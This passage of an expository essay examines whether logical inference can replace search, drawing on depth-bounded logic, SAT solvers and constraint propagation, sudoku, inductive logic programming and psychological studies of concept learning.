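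Hintikka thought that the scandal of deduction did not affect propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", because a mechanical procedure can decide whether any conclusion in it follows from its premises. D'Agostino and Floridi reply that such a procedure is little use if it takes too long. No known procedure is always fast, and most computer scientists believe that none can be.

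They propose to separate the information a reasoner holds from *virtual information*, which she does not hold but has to suppose temporarily to reach the conclusion. They compare this to matching two paper triangles on a table that are mirror images of each other. Sliding the triangles won't make one cover the other, so somebody has to lift one off the table and turn it over. The inhabitants of a flat world would have to imagine leaving it to see that the triangles match. Similarly, someone who supposes a statement, draws a conclusion and then drops the supposition has temporarily gone beyond the information she holds.

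At *depth 0*, a reasoner makes no such trips. If she knows "P or Q" and "not P", she may conclude Q, because anyone who knew this and denied Q would have misunderstood the word "or". She may also conclude Q from "if P then Q" and P. Such steps can form long chains, and one of D'Agostino and Floridi's examples takes eleven steps to get from seven premises to its conclusion.

Some very easy conclusions are nevertheless out of reach at depth 0. Suppose Ann knows three things:

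- The train or the bus is running.
- If the train is running, she can get home.
- If the bus is running, she can get home.

She can obviously get home, but she doesn't know whether the train is running or whether the bus is, so she can't apply either "if" statement. She has to suppose first that the train is running, in which case she can get home, and then that it isn't, in which case the bus must be running and she can still get home. Since she can get home either way, she can drop the suppositions and keep the conclusion.

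A reasoner can reach a conclusion at *depth k* if, for some simple statement P, she can reach it at depth k − 1 both by supposing that P is true and by supposing that P is false. If one supposition leads to a contradiction, she only needs to reach the conclusion from the other. The weakened bit puzzle has depth 1, because supposing that a is 0 contradicts the clues and supposing that a is 1 gives the answer.

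Only nested suppositions add depth. A reasoner can make a hundred suppositions and stay at depth 1, as long as she drops each before making the next. D'Agostino and Floridi also give, for each depth, an upper bound on how long it takes to decide whether a conclusion follows at that depth.

| Depth | Suppositions in force at once | Upper bound for a problem of length n | Effect on the bound of doubling n |
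|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | proportional to n^2 | 4 times as large |
| 1 | one | proportional to n^4 | 16 times as large |
| 2 | up to two | proportional to n^6 | 64 times as large |
| no limit | any number | exponential | roughly squared |

With no limit on depth, the reasoner can reach everything that follows in ordinary propositional logic.

*Logic and Bounded Rationality. Classical Propositional Logic*, a web page by LUCI, a logic group in Milan, illustrates the difference with sudoku. In an easy step, the digits already on the grid rule out every digit but 2 for one square. In a harder step, the player has to consider several ways of filling in other squares and notice that each puts a 4 in the same place. LUCI suggests measuring a puzzle's difficulty by how deeply such suppositions are nested.

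The line also matches how some programs work. In *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) describe depth 0 as a generalisation of unit resolution. If a program has established that at least one of several statements is true and that one of them is false, unit resolution removes the false one from the list. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay find the same approach in Stålmarck's method, which limits nested suppositions and has led to widely used techniques for checking software.

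This result is valuable to people who think that inference replaces search, because it gives them an exact boundary between propagation and case splits, and anyone can check on which side a conclusion falls. A lucky guess doesn't change the depth of a conclusion, because that depends on the premises and the rules.

The boundary between inference and search may not be quite where this view puts it, though. Ann's reasoning about the train and the bus includes a case split, but it is a valid deduction, so it is inference by any ordinary standard. D'Agostino and Floridi distinguish shallow deduction from deep deduction, not deduction from search.

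The boundary also depends on which rules count as basic. The sharper solver of the weakened puzzle concluded that a equals d without supposing anything. D'Agostino and Floridi's rules do not combine two relations between unknown bits into a third, so under those rules she would need a supposition about one of the bits to reach this conclusion. A logic with a rule for combining them would put her reasoning at depth 0. D'Agostino and Floridi chose their rules on principle, because the rules use only the meanings of the logical words. But a solver who has learned other rules can avoid some of the suppositions that theirs require.

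### Choosing what to derive

One objection is that inference may only replace a search through answers with a search through proofs. Infinitely many statements follow from any premises, so a reasoner has to choose which to derive, and if she chooses badly, she has to try something else.

Some of D'Agostino and Floridi's rules illustrate the difficulty. These rules build longer statements out of shorter ones, as when a reasoner goes from P to "P or Q". She can always apply such a rule, but it may take her away from the answer. In Ann's case, she could keep adding "or" clauses forever without reaching it.

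They solve this by restricting deduction to a fixed list of statements, the parts of the premises and the conclusion. They prove that a depth-0 deduction from consistent premises never needs any other statement. The number of parts grows only in proportion to the length of the problem, so a program can apply every rule in every possible way to the statements on the list and stop when nothing new appears, without guessing which statements will be useful.

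The order in which a program applies the constraints doesn't change the result. For example, if A, B and C are whole numbers from 1 to 4, where A is less than B and B is less than C, the program can start with either constraint, alternate between them, and end with the same possible values for each number.

| Step | Starting with "A is less than B" | Starting with "B is less than C" |
|---|---|---|
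| 1 | A 1–3, B 2–4, C 1–4 | A 1–4, B 1–3, C 2–4 |
| 2 | A 1–3, B 2–3, C 3–4 | A 1–2, B 2–3, C 2–4 |
| 3 | A 1–2, B 2–3, C 3–4 | A 1–2, B 2–3, C 3–4 |

The two runs pass through different stages and end in the same place.

Schulte and Tack (2009) state the general theorem. They define a *propagator* as a procedure that uses a constraint to delete values. A propagator is *monotonic* if giving it fewer values to start with never makes it leave more. Any set of monotonic propagators has exactly one end state, which a program reaches by applying them repeatedly until none can delete anything.

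To see why, suppose that two runs ended differently, so that the first deleted a value that the second kept. Consider the earliest such deletion. Everything the first run had deleted before it is also missing from the second run's end state, so every value left in that end state was still present in the first run just before the deletion. Propagators are monotonic, so the one that deleted the value in the first run can also delete it from the second run's end state, which means the second run had not finished.

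Apt's *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* shows that several standard propagation algorithms are forms of chaotic iteration, in which a program can apply functions in different orders and reach the same result. Schulte and Stuckey (2008) describe how a solver can save work by choosing well which propagators to run and when, but a poor choice only wastes time. On this view, choosing the order is not search, just as deciding what to take out of a suitcase first is not searching for a way to unpack it.

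This is a good reply to the objection, but order-independence alone is not enough to support it. A program that tests all sixteen strings also finds 1001 whatever order it tests them in. The choice of steps in propagation is harmless because each step deletes only impossible values and so never has to be undone. The testing program, by contrast, proposes 0000 and then has to reject it.

The reply also assumes that the propagators are monotonic. Schulte and Tack note that all models require propagators never to add values, but only some also require monotonicity. Without it, applying the propagators in different orders may give different results, so a solver may have a reason to prefer one order to another.

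The theorem also does not help anyone decide which propagators to use. Two programs with different propagators can stop at different places on the same problem. In the weakened puzzle, a program that looks at one clue at a time deletes nothing, while one that combines clues can find the answer, as the sharper solver did. Combining more variables lets a program deduce more, but Dechter points out that the time required grows exponentially with the number of variables combined. So somebody has to decide how much to deduce, and a bad decision may leave the problem unsolved.

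When propagation stops with several possibilities left, the solver has to suppose something, and she can choose wrongly, as she does if she supposes that a is 0 in the weakened puzzle. Her first supposition may also matter a great deal, since one may settle all the other variables at once and another hardly any.

The reply fails altogether when no finite list contains everything worth deriving. This happens in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. No mechanical procedure can decide, for every first-order argument, whether the conclusion follows. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025), in *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic*, outline a similar hierarchy of approximations for it. But a mathematician looking for a proof cannot simply derive everything until the theorem appears. She has to choose what to derive, and she can spend years deriving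 true statements that don't help her prove it.

The rules of chess and the placement of the pieces also imply many facts, and the chess player did not derive them all. The player noticed that White's bishop could block the g-file, and that a rook on g4 would cut the queen off from f3. These constraints left few moves, and choosing among them took little trial and error. But propagation starts from constraints that somebody has already stated, so its order-independence doesn't show whether the player found these constraints by search.

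## Exchanging search for inference in computer solvers

Computer solvers are a good place to compare the two views, because a programmer can record every step that a program takes. Here are two clauses about the bits a and b, where a *clause* is a statement that at least one of several things is true:

- a is 1 or b is 1.
- a is 1 or b is 0.

Together they imply that a is 1. Propagating one clause at a time doesn't establish this, because each clause alone allows either value of either bit. A program can establish it by trying a = 0. The first clause then makes b 1 and the second makes b 0, which is impossible, so a must be 1.

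Another way is *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses containing opposite values for one bit and drops that bit. Here the bit is b, and dropping it leaves "a is 1 or a is 1". This gives the answer in one step, without supposing anything.

On the narrow definition, the program that supposed something has searched a little and the one that used resolution has not. But the proof that resolution is valid relies on a case split. If b is 1, the second clause forces a to be 1, and if b is 0, the first clause does. Whoever proved the rule made this split once, so a program that uses the rule never has to repeat it.

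We can also turn a failed search into a proof. Suppose we add the clauses "a is 0 or c is 1" and "a is 0 or c is 0", so that the puzzle has no solution. A program that tries both values of a fails twice. Resolving the clauses that caused the first failure gives "a is 1", and resolving those that caused the second gives "a is 0". These two results contradict each other, which completes the proof. Any backtracking program that runs out of possibilities yields a resolution proof like this, no longer than the record of its run.

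The translation works only for failures, since a program that supposes the right values at once leaves no contradictions to resolve.

### Eliminating and splitting

In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a method that uses resolution to decide whether a set of clauses has a solution. It eliminates one variable at a time, by combining every clause that needs the variable to be true with every clause that needs it to be false, and then setting the old clauses aside. Rish and Dechter, in *Resolution versus Search* (2000), give an example with five variables, which could stand for five people who may come to a party:

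- Chris is not coming.
- Ann, Bob or Chris is coming.
- If Ann comes, Bob or Eve comes.
- If Bob comes, Chris or Dan comes.

There are 32 possible guest lists. Eliminating Ann from the second and third statements gives "Bob, Chris or Eve is coming". Eliminating Bob from this result and the fourth statement gives "Chris, Dan or Eve is coming". Chris isn't coming, so Dan or Eve is.

The program then goes through the guests in the opposite order. It can leave Eve out, since nothing yet requires her to come. Dan must then come, Chris must not, Bob must, and either choice works for Ann. For each guest, the program can pick any value the clauses allow, and it never has to undo a choice.

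Two years later Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland changed one rule. The old program combined clauses to get rid of a variable, while the new one set the variable to true and, if that failed, to false. Rish and Dechter call this a minor syntactic change, made to stop the program from running out of memory, but it turned an inference program into a backtracking one. The 1962 version soon overshadowed the original.

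In Rish and Dechter's experiments, whether elimination or splitting was faster depended on the structure of the problem. Elimination was very inefficient on clauses generated uniformly at random, but it was several orders of magnitude faster than splitting on problems whose variables formed chains or trees of small, overlapping groups. Real problems often have this form. In a schedule for switching power generators on and off, for example, a rule that a unit must run for at least three hours links only hours that are close together.

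### The price in memory

Elimination can create clauses faster than it removes them. If ten clauses need a variable to be true and ten need it to be false, the program may replace those twenty clauses with a hundred. Eliminating the variables in a good order helps. In one of Rish and Dechter's examples, four clauses all mention A. Eliminating A first produces four new clauses, while leaving A until last produces none.

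A number called the *induced width* measures how bad this can get. In Dechter's diagram, each dot is a variable, and a line joins any two variables that share a clause. Eliminating a variable adds lines between all its remaining neighbours, since a new clause may connect them. The induced width is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any variable has when the program eliminates it, using the order that makes this number smallest.

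A chain has an induced width of 1. The weakened bit puzzle forms a loop and has an induced width of 2. The sharper solver in effect eliminated b and c from the puzzle, so it did not have to suppose anything.

If the induced width is w, a variable can leave behind up to 3^(w+1) clauses, because each of the w + 1 variables involved can appear in a clause as true, as false or not at all. That is 27 clauses for a width of 2 and 177,147 for a width of 10. For a width of 30 it is more than 600 trillion, which no computer can store. Splitting needs hardly any memory beyond the clauses, since the program only has to remember its current suppositions.

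| | Splitting | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case time | exponential in the number of variables | exponential in the induced width |
| Typical time | often far below the worst case | close to the worst case |
| Memory | proportional to the number of variables | exponential in the induced width |
| Result | one solution | clauses from which every solution follows without a wrong choice |

Elimination therefore saves a lot of work when the width is small, but when the width is large it may replace a program that takes too long with one that needs too much memory. Someone also has to choose the order. Rish and Dechter note that finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so no known method is always fast, though simple rules of thumb often find a good one.

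A program can also combine search and inference. Dechter (2013), in *Constraint Processing and Probabilistic Reasoning from Graphical Models Perspective*, suggests trying values for just enough variables to break every loop in the diagram. If three bits are enough, the program has at most eight loop-free problems, and it can solve each by inference with little memory. Rish and Dechter, in *To Guess Or To Think?*, report that backtracking and resolution can each be inefficient alone, and propose programs that limit how much resolution they do.

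Hooker, Ottosson and colleagues (2000) explain in *A scheme for unifying optimization and constraint satisfaction methods* why most constraint solvers combine search and inference in some way. Search may find a good solution early, but it has to examine many others before it can tell that the solution is good. Inference can rule out whole families of solutions, but this does not itself find one. The local search methods that Meseguer describes in *Towards 40 Years of Constraint Reasoning* are an extreme case. They repeatedly change a complete candidate solution to reduce the number of broken constraints, and cannot guarantee finding a solution even if one exists.

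Hooker and colleagues illustrate the benefit of combining methods with this problem: choose three different whole numbers x, y and z from 1 to 5 so that 4x + 2y + 4z is at least 17 and 4x + 3y + 5z is as small as possible. There are sixty ways to choose the numbers, and the best is 2, 3 and 1, which gives 22. Splitting combined with propagation examined nine situations to find this answer and prove it best. A method that solves easier versions of the problem that allow fractions examined eleven, and a combination of the two examined seven. The example shows how both kinds of inference can cut the same search, though Hooker and colleagues warn against reading it as a contest between the methods.

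### Learning from dead ends

Suppose the two clauses about a and b belong to a much larger problem. A backtracking program has already guessed values for fifty other bits when it tries a = 0 and fails. It switches to a = 1 and continues. Later it changes one of the fifty guesses, tries a = 0 again, and fails for the same reason.

*Clause learning* prevents this. After each failure, the program works out which suppositions caused it and records a new clause that forbids them. Here the fifty other bits did not contribute to the failure, so the program records "a is 1". Resolution would have derived the same clause, but this program got it by trying suppositions that failed.

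When a solver records values that conflict, a shorter record rules out more combinations. In an example of Dechter's, a program gets stuck after giving four variables the values 2, 2, 1 and 2. It could record that those four values don't go together, which would only keep it from repeating that combination. Or it could find that the last two values are already incompatible, or that the last variable can never be 2.

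If a backtracking program keeps everything it learns, Dechter's limits on its time and memory are both exponential in the induced width, just as they are for elimination. It then uses about as much of both as an inference program does. In practice, these solvers delete old learned clauses that seem unlikely to be useful.

The likeness between search and inference extends beyond the computation they require. In *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers as Resolution Engines*, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2011) proved that a clause-learning program that is free to restart can simulate general resolution. For any resolution proof that a problem has no solution, some run of the program is longer by at most a polynomial factor. Plain splitting cannot do this, because it corresponds to proofs that derive a clause again each time they need it, and for some problems such proofs are exponentially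 longer.

But the theorem only guarantees that a good run exists, and the program still has to suppose the right things in the right order. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2011), showed that random suppositions are enough when there is a proof in which every clause is short. If no clause in the proof mentions more than k of the n variables, the program will probably finish after at most on the order of n^(2k+2) failures. When k is 3, this is n^8, which is polynomial but not small.

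Finding a proof is hard in general. *On the Complexity of Finding Narrow Proofs* (2012) shows that no program can always decide in polynomial time whether a problem with clauses of up to three variables has a resolution proof with no clause over a given length. The paper proves that this task is complete for exponential time, so the result does not rest on an unproved assumption. Atserias and Müller showed in 2020 that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no program can reliably find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

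These results count against the view that inference simply removes search. A program can avoid choosing what to derive by deriving every clause up to some length. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses of up to three variables, which is manageable, but more than 17 quadrillion of up to ten. If the shortest proof needs clauses that long, the program has to choose which ones to derive and can choose badly.

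Some programmers have made the search for a proof explicit. *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* describes a program that moves through collections of derived clauses, greedily and partly at random, searching for a contradiction. Each step is a resolution, so the program only makes inferences. It also performs a local search, generating and evaluating collections of clauses instead of possible answers.

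Clause-learning programs nevertheless solve many industrial problems with enormous numbers of variables. Researchers are still trying to explain why, and *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) is one attempt.

### How many sudokus need a guess?

Norvig's sudoku program uses two rules to propagate constraints. If a square has only one possible digit, the program removes that digit from the other squares in the same row, column and box. If a digit has only one possible place in a row, column or box, the program puts it there. These rules solved the first puzzle on a list of easy ones. On the first puzzle from a hard list, they left 61 squares open and about 4.6 × 10^38 ways of filling them.

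The program then had to try digits. Propagation had left 6 and 9 for one square, and trying 9 soon led to a contradiction, which removed half of the 4.6 × 10^38 possibilities. The program finished the puzzle after looking at only 25 possibilities. Over 95 hard puzzles, it looked at an average of 64 per puzzle.

In *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, Simonis measured how many puzzles a program can solve without search, using propagation of different strengths. The weakest kind only removes a settled square's digit from the other squares in its row, column and box. The strongest also combines the constraints on rows, columns and boxes. Simonis also tested *shaving*, in which a program tries each remaining digit in each square, propagates, and deletes the digit if a contradiction results.

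| Puzzles | Number | Weakest propagation | Strongest propagation | Strong propagation and shaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mail*, ungraded | 150 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| *The Times*, "fiendish" | 25 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *Daily Telegraph*, "diabolical" | 12 | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Collection with 17 given digits | 7,611 | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| Collection of mostly very hard puzzles | 100 | 0% | 14% | 100% |

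Propagation much like Norvig's two rules solved 49% of the 7,611 puzzles with 17 given digits, the fewest then known to give a unique solution.

The table's last column matters most to this dispute, because Simonis counts a puzzle that yields to shaving as solved without search. Shaving means supposing a digit to see what follows. Norvig's program did the same with the 9, and Norvig called it search. Unlike Norvig's program, shaving drops each supposition before making the next, which keeps it at D'Agostino and Floridi's depth 1. Nobody disputes what the program does, only whether it counts as search. On the narrow definition it does, with single digits in single squares as the candidates.

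Counting the situations a program examines can also mislead. FICO's *all_different*, a manual page for a commercial solver, reports that the program examined 2,712 situations to solve a sudoku with weak propagation and one with strong propagation. If a programmer put an entire solver inside the propagation step, the count would be one for every puzzle, so a fair comparison has to include the work done inside each step. The saving in the manual's example was real, because the time spent searching fell from 0.41 seconds to roughly zero.

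Sudokus may also make propagation look more effective than it generally is, because people design them to be solved by logic. In a message that Kish quotes on a mailing list, Simonis wrote that strengthening a model to avoid search works very well on puzzles but less well on other kinds of problem.

### Odd and even

The clues in the four-bit puzzle that two bits are equal or differ are parity clues, which specify whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Parity clues can also cover more than two bits. Suppose a, b and c contain an odd number of 1s, and b, c and d contain an even number. Adding the two clues counts b and c twice, so they cancel out. This leaves an odd number of 1s in a and d, so those two bits differ.

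A program can eliminate one bit after another in this way, as in Gauss-Jordan elimination. This takes about n^3 steps for n bits, whereas there are 2^n candidates. For a thousand bits, that is about a billion steps, while the number of candidates has 302 digits. Memory isn't an obstacle either, however the clues are connected, because each addition replaces one clue with another and the number of clues never grows.

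A program that works with clauses also does inference, but it may make little progress on the same problem. It needs 512 clauses to express one parity clue about ten bits, and Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that for some contradictory sets of parity clues, every resolution proof is exponentially long.

If each clue has a 10% chance of being wrong, enough clues still determine the answer in principle. A proposed string is easy to test, because the correct one agrees with about 90% of the clues and any other with about half. But elimination no longer works, because adding clues together also adds their errors. The sum of two clues is right if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. The sum of ten is right about 55% of the time, and the sum of twenty only slightly more than half the time.

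No efficient method is known for this problem, which computer scientists call *learning parity with noise*. One approach is to pick n clues at random, assume they are all right, solve them by elimination, test the result on the remaining clues, and start again if it fails. For 100 bits, this takes about 38,000 attempts on average, which is far better than testing 2^100 strings. For 500 bits, it takes more than 10^22. The program now searches through sets of clues instead of strings, and uses inference within each attempt. Other methods do better, but their running time still grows almost exponentially. Cryptographers have designed security schemes that rely on the problem being hard, although nobody has proved that it is.

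The exact and noisy problems have the same 2^n candidates, and it is easy to recognise the answer to either. So we cannot judge how much search a reasoner needs from the size of a hypothesis space or the ease of testing its members. Elimination needs a relation between the clues that stays reliable when the program combines hundreds of them, and a little noise destroys that reliability. Newell and Simon were right that a solver needs structure in the problem, but structure can determine the answer without being enough to guide a solver to it.

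### The checkerboard again

For the chessboard with two corners missing, a clause-learning program is given statements that some domino covers each square and that no two dominoes overlap. Alekhnovich (2004), in *Mutilated Chessboard Problem Is Exponentially Hard for Resolution*, proved that even the shortest resolution proof that no covering exists grows exponentially with the size of the board. Any run that ends by finding no covering can be turned into such a proof, so even lucky guesses can't spare the program this exponential growth.

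Writing the problem as equations instead of clauses makes it easy, and here that choice matters far more than how cleverly a program searches. The ordinary damaged board has 108 places where a domino could lie. Give each place an unknown number, 1 if there is a domino there and 0 if not. For each of the 62 squares, the unknowns for the places that include it must add up to 1. Adding the equations for the 32 squares of one colour counts every place once, so the total number of dominoes is 32. Adding the other 30 equations also counts every place once, but gives a total of 30. Ordinary elimination will find this contradiction without any information about colours.

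Short proofs in clauses also exist if the program may use a rule stronger than resolution. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, used a different argument from the colouring. When two horizontal dominoes lie one above the other and fill a two-by-two block, two vertical ones could fill the same block. So if a covering exists, one exists without the horizontal pair, and the program can forbid that pair. Related programs by the same researchers have found proofs of this kind automatically.

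Steps like this don't quite fit Dechter's division between search and inference. In her division, inference leaves the set of solutions unchanged, but forbidding the horizontal pair might remove some. The program isn't guessing either, because it will never have to undo the step. The same is true of the first two choices of colour on the map of Australia.

### Shrinking the space before searching it

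Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, tried exchanging search for inference in machine learning. They work on *inductive logic programming*, in which a program receives background facts and examples and looks for a set of logical rules that explains the examples. With only eight relations, such as "odd" and "is the first item of", and modest limits on length, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A hypothesis can be any set of these rules, so the hypothesis space contains at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses.

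Their program, Shrinker, looks at the background facts before it sees any examples and finds rules that cannot belong to the best hypothesis. There are four kinds:

- rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even
- rules with a condition that follows from the others, such as "is a whole number" next to "is odd"
- rules that give one thing two names, as when B and C are both the first item of the same list
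- rules with a condition that is always true, such as that a list has some length

Another program, Popper, then searches what is left. It generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out others. If a rule explains none of the positive examples, for instance, no stricter version of it will either.

Cropper and colleagues compared Popper with and without Shrinker on 419 tasks, which included visual puzzles, drug design and learning the rules of games from records of play. They gave Shrinker ten seconds and Popper up to an hour. Shrinker made learning significantly faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. It made no significant difference on the rest. The 20-minute average is a minimum, because Popper often ran out of time without Shrinker.

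The abstract reports a best case in which the time fell from over 10 hours to 2 seconds. In longer runs with a 24-hour limit, the time for one game task fell from about 6.5 hours to 1 second, and for another from 10 hours to 33 seconds. Those reductions are not typical, and on a task about scoring in rock, paper, scissors, the time fell from about six minutes to 51 seconds.

Shrinker sped up learning mainly by removing rules that were equivalent to shorter ones, and less by removing rules that could never apply. When it removed only rules with a condition that followed from the others, learning was faster on 154 tasks, and those took 73% less time on average. When it removed only rules that could never apply, learning was faster on 38 tasks, and those took 27% less time.

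Shrinker finds the first two kinds of rule by brute force. It builds small combinations of conditions and checks each against the facts, which is search in the narrow sense. The work grows exponentially with the size of the combinations, and the experiments stopped at three conditions. Running this search for a hundred seconds was no better overall than running it for ten, since it made learning faster on 26 tasks and slower on 27. The exchange is still worthwhile because checking a small combination takes little time and can remove an enormous number of hypotheses. The results can also be reused for every task with the same background facts.

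Shrinker depends on those facts being complete. It treats anything not listed as false, so a gap could lead it to delete a needed rule. Accuracy rose significantly on 15 tasks and fell on 24. Cropper and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to a quirk of Popper that prevents it from writing certain rules in their shorter form.

### When planning becomes inference

So far, "inference" has meant a way of reaching an answer. In statistics and machine learning, it often means the question of how probable something is, given the observations. *Planning as Inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) reviews work that turns planning into such a question. A planner pretends she has already reached her goal and asks which actions probably got her there.

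Suppose there are three routes to the station, and the chance of catching the train is 90% on the first, 30% on the second and zero on the third. The planner starts by treating all three routes as equally likely. Given that she caught the train, the probability that she took the first route is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0), or 75%, and the probability that she took the second is 25%, so she takes the first.

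She would have made the same choice if she had compared the three chances, and the calculation uses the same three numbers. A journey with ten junctions and three ways to go at each has 3^10 = 59,049 possible plans. A program could work out the probabilities by listing and scoring every plan, or by dealing with one junction at a time if the choices affect each other only locally. *Bucket Elimination* (2013) describes a single scheme that does the latter for probabilities and also covers Davis and Putnam's elimination of variables from clauses.

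A program can also answer questions about probability by searching. *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search* (2014) does this with a descendant of the splitting program of 1962. "Inference" in that title refers to the question and "search" to the method, so the two words don't conflict. But if the kind of question being answered is enough to make something inference, then a program that lists all 59,049 plans and scores each one is also inferring, and "inference" is as broad a word as "search" in the wide sense.

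## What people do when they solve problems and form concepts

Psychologists have to infer the steps of a person's reasoning from choices, mistakes, solution times and spoken reports, because they can't print out those steps as a programmer can with a solver's. This evidence can often show whether someone tested possible answers one at a time or ruled out many at once. It is less good at showing how the person ruled them out, which is the subject of much of the dispute about search.

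### Choosing cards

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin laid out 81 cards. Each card showed one, two or three figures (crosses, circles or squares) in one of three colours, surrounded by one, two or three borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and pointed to a card that fitted it. The participant then chose cards one at a time and learned whether each one fitted. In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn notes that psychologists have since adapted this task to study many influences on thinking.

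Suppose the first card shows three red circles with two borders. The rule may or may not depend on each of the card's four attributes, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules fit the card, including the rule that accepts every card.

Some people *scan*. A successive scanner picks a rule, such as "circles", and chooses cards to test it. A simultaneous scanner tries to track every rule that could still be right, which puts a heavy load on memory. Other people *focus* by keeping the first card in mind and choosing cards that differ from it in one attribute.

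| Card chosen | Fits? | What the person learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **two** red circles, two borders | yes | number doesn't matter | 8 |
| three **green** circles, two borders | no | colour matters | 4 |
| three red **crosses**, two borders | no | shape matters | 2 |
| three red circles, **one** border | yes | borders don't matter | 1 |

Someone who focuses narrows sixteen rules to one in four steps without having to think of any rule before the end. Bruner and colleagues also described *focus gambling*, a riskier version in which people change two attributes at once. If the new card fits, neither attribute matters and only four rules are left, but if it doesn't fit, twelve are left.

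When Bruner and colleagues took the cards away and had people solve a problem in their heads, focusers did much better than scanners. One would expect this if focusers had to remember only one card and a few facts about it, while scanners had to remember rules.

Focusing is good evidence for the view that narrowing can replace search, because the focuser eliminates many rules at once without listing them. Newell and Simon could reply that the first card is a first draft of the rule, "three red circles with two borders", which the focuser revises until it is correct. That description fits the same steps equally well. Scanning and focusing, however, differ in more than wording, because scanners and focusers choose different cards and have different difficulties.

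The same contrast appears in the game of Twenty Questions. Frederic Mosher and Joan Hornsby (1966) showed children 42 pictures and let them ask yes-or-no questions to find out which one the experimenter had in mind. Six-year-olds mostly asked about single pictures, while eleven-year-olds mostly asked questions that could rule out many at once, such as whether the object was a toy.

### Which hypothesis does she hold?

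Some psychologists in the 1960s thought people did worse than a careful scanner. In Frank Restle's 1962 theory, someone who makes a mistake picks a new hypothesis at random from the full set, without remembering which ones they have already ruled out.

Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, tested the idea that learners remember nothing from earlier trials by switching which of two cues was relevant while people were still learning. Learners with no memory of earlier trials would have nothing to unlearn, so the switches should have made no difference, but they slowed people down. Trabasso and Bower proposed instead that people eliminate cues that conflict with what they have seen, but later forget that they eliminated them.

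The psychologist Marvin Levine found a way to tell which hypothesis a person held at each stage and used it in *Hypothesis behavior by humans during discrimination learning* (1966). On each trial, people saw two patterns side by side, such as a large black X and a small white T, and chose one. The right answer depended on one of eight features: large, small, black, white, X, T, left or right.

Four *blank trials*, with no feedback, followed each trial on which the experimenter said "right" or "wrong". As the course chapter *Attention & Categorization* explains, if the T is on the left twice and then on the right twice, someone who believes the answer is T will choose left, left, right, right. The experimenter arranges size and colour so that each of the eight hypotheses produces a different pattern of choices. There are sixteen possible patterns, so someone who chose at random would match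 a hypothesis half the time. The chapter reports that 98% of people's patterns matched a hypothesis.

*The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals* (Halff, 1971) reports 91% for a version with sixteen hypotheses. It also reports that Levine's subjects kept their hypothesis about 94% of the time after hearing "right" and dropped it about 99% of the time after hearing "wrong".

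The feedback also bears on hypotheses the person isn't using, so she could be doing more than testing one hypothesis at a time. Levine chose the patterns so that each round of feedback ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses, and someone with a perfect memory would go from eight to four, then two, then one. Someone who tested one hypothesis at a time and discarded only the ones that failed would still have seven to choose from after her first mistake, however late it came.

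One can tell where people fell between these extremes from how often they moved to the correct hypothesis straight after their first mistake. In Halff's model, a person either still has the narrowed set or starts again with all the hypotheses. For Levine's 1966 experiment, which had eight hypotheses, he estimates a 78% chance that the person still has the narrowed set when four remain. The chance of choosing the right one is then 0.78 × 1/4 + 0.22 × 1/8, or about 22%, the same as choosing at random from 4.5 hypotheses. The table gives the same calculation for Halff's other estimates, including those for Levine's 1969 experiment with sixteen hypotheses.

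| Hypotheses at the start | First mistake on trial | Left after perfect elimination | Left after one-at-a-time testing | People chose as if from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 8 | 15 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 4.2 |

People were much closer to perfect elimination than to one-at-a-time testing. They must have ruled out some hypotheses on earlier trials, while they were still getting the answers right, because the latest feedback alone would have left four hypotheses out of eight, or eight out of sixteen, on every trial. These figures are averages, though, so the group could have included some people who eliminated perfectly and others who kept starting again.

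### Eliminating before the answer arrives

Levine thought that people do most of this elimination before hearing whether they are right. A person about to choose the large black X can already drop "small", "white" and "T" by assuming her choice is correct. She has no more work to do if she is right, but if she is wrong, she has dropped the wrong half of the hypotheses and must go back over the display from memory.

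Halff tested this with forty students, who each solved sixteen problems with sixteen hypotheses. Some saw the correct pattern again when they heard "wrong", some when they heard "right", some both times and some not at all. Seeing it again after a mistake raised the proportion of mistakes that led straight to the correct hypothesis from about 21% to between 28% and 31%. It also raised the proportion of next hypotheses that fit the pattern just shown from about 88% to almost 98%. Seeing the pattern again after a correct choice had no significant effect.

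This fits Levine's account well. It also suggests that people fall short of perfect elimination partly because they forget what they saw, not only because they reason badly. In the model, people became less likely to keep the narrowed set as it got smaller, which is odd because a shorter list should be easier to remember. Halff suggests that people who lose the set may start again from the last pattern they saw, which would explain part of the decline.

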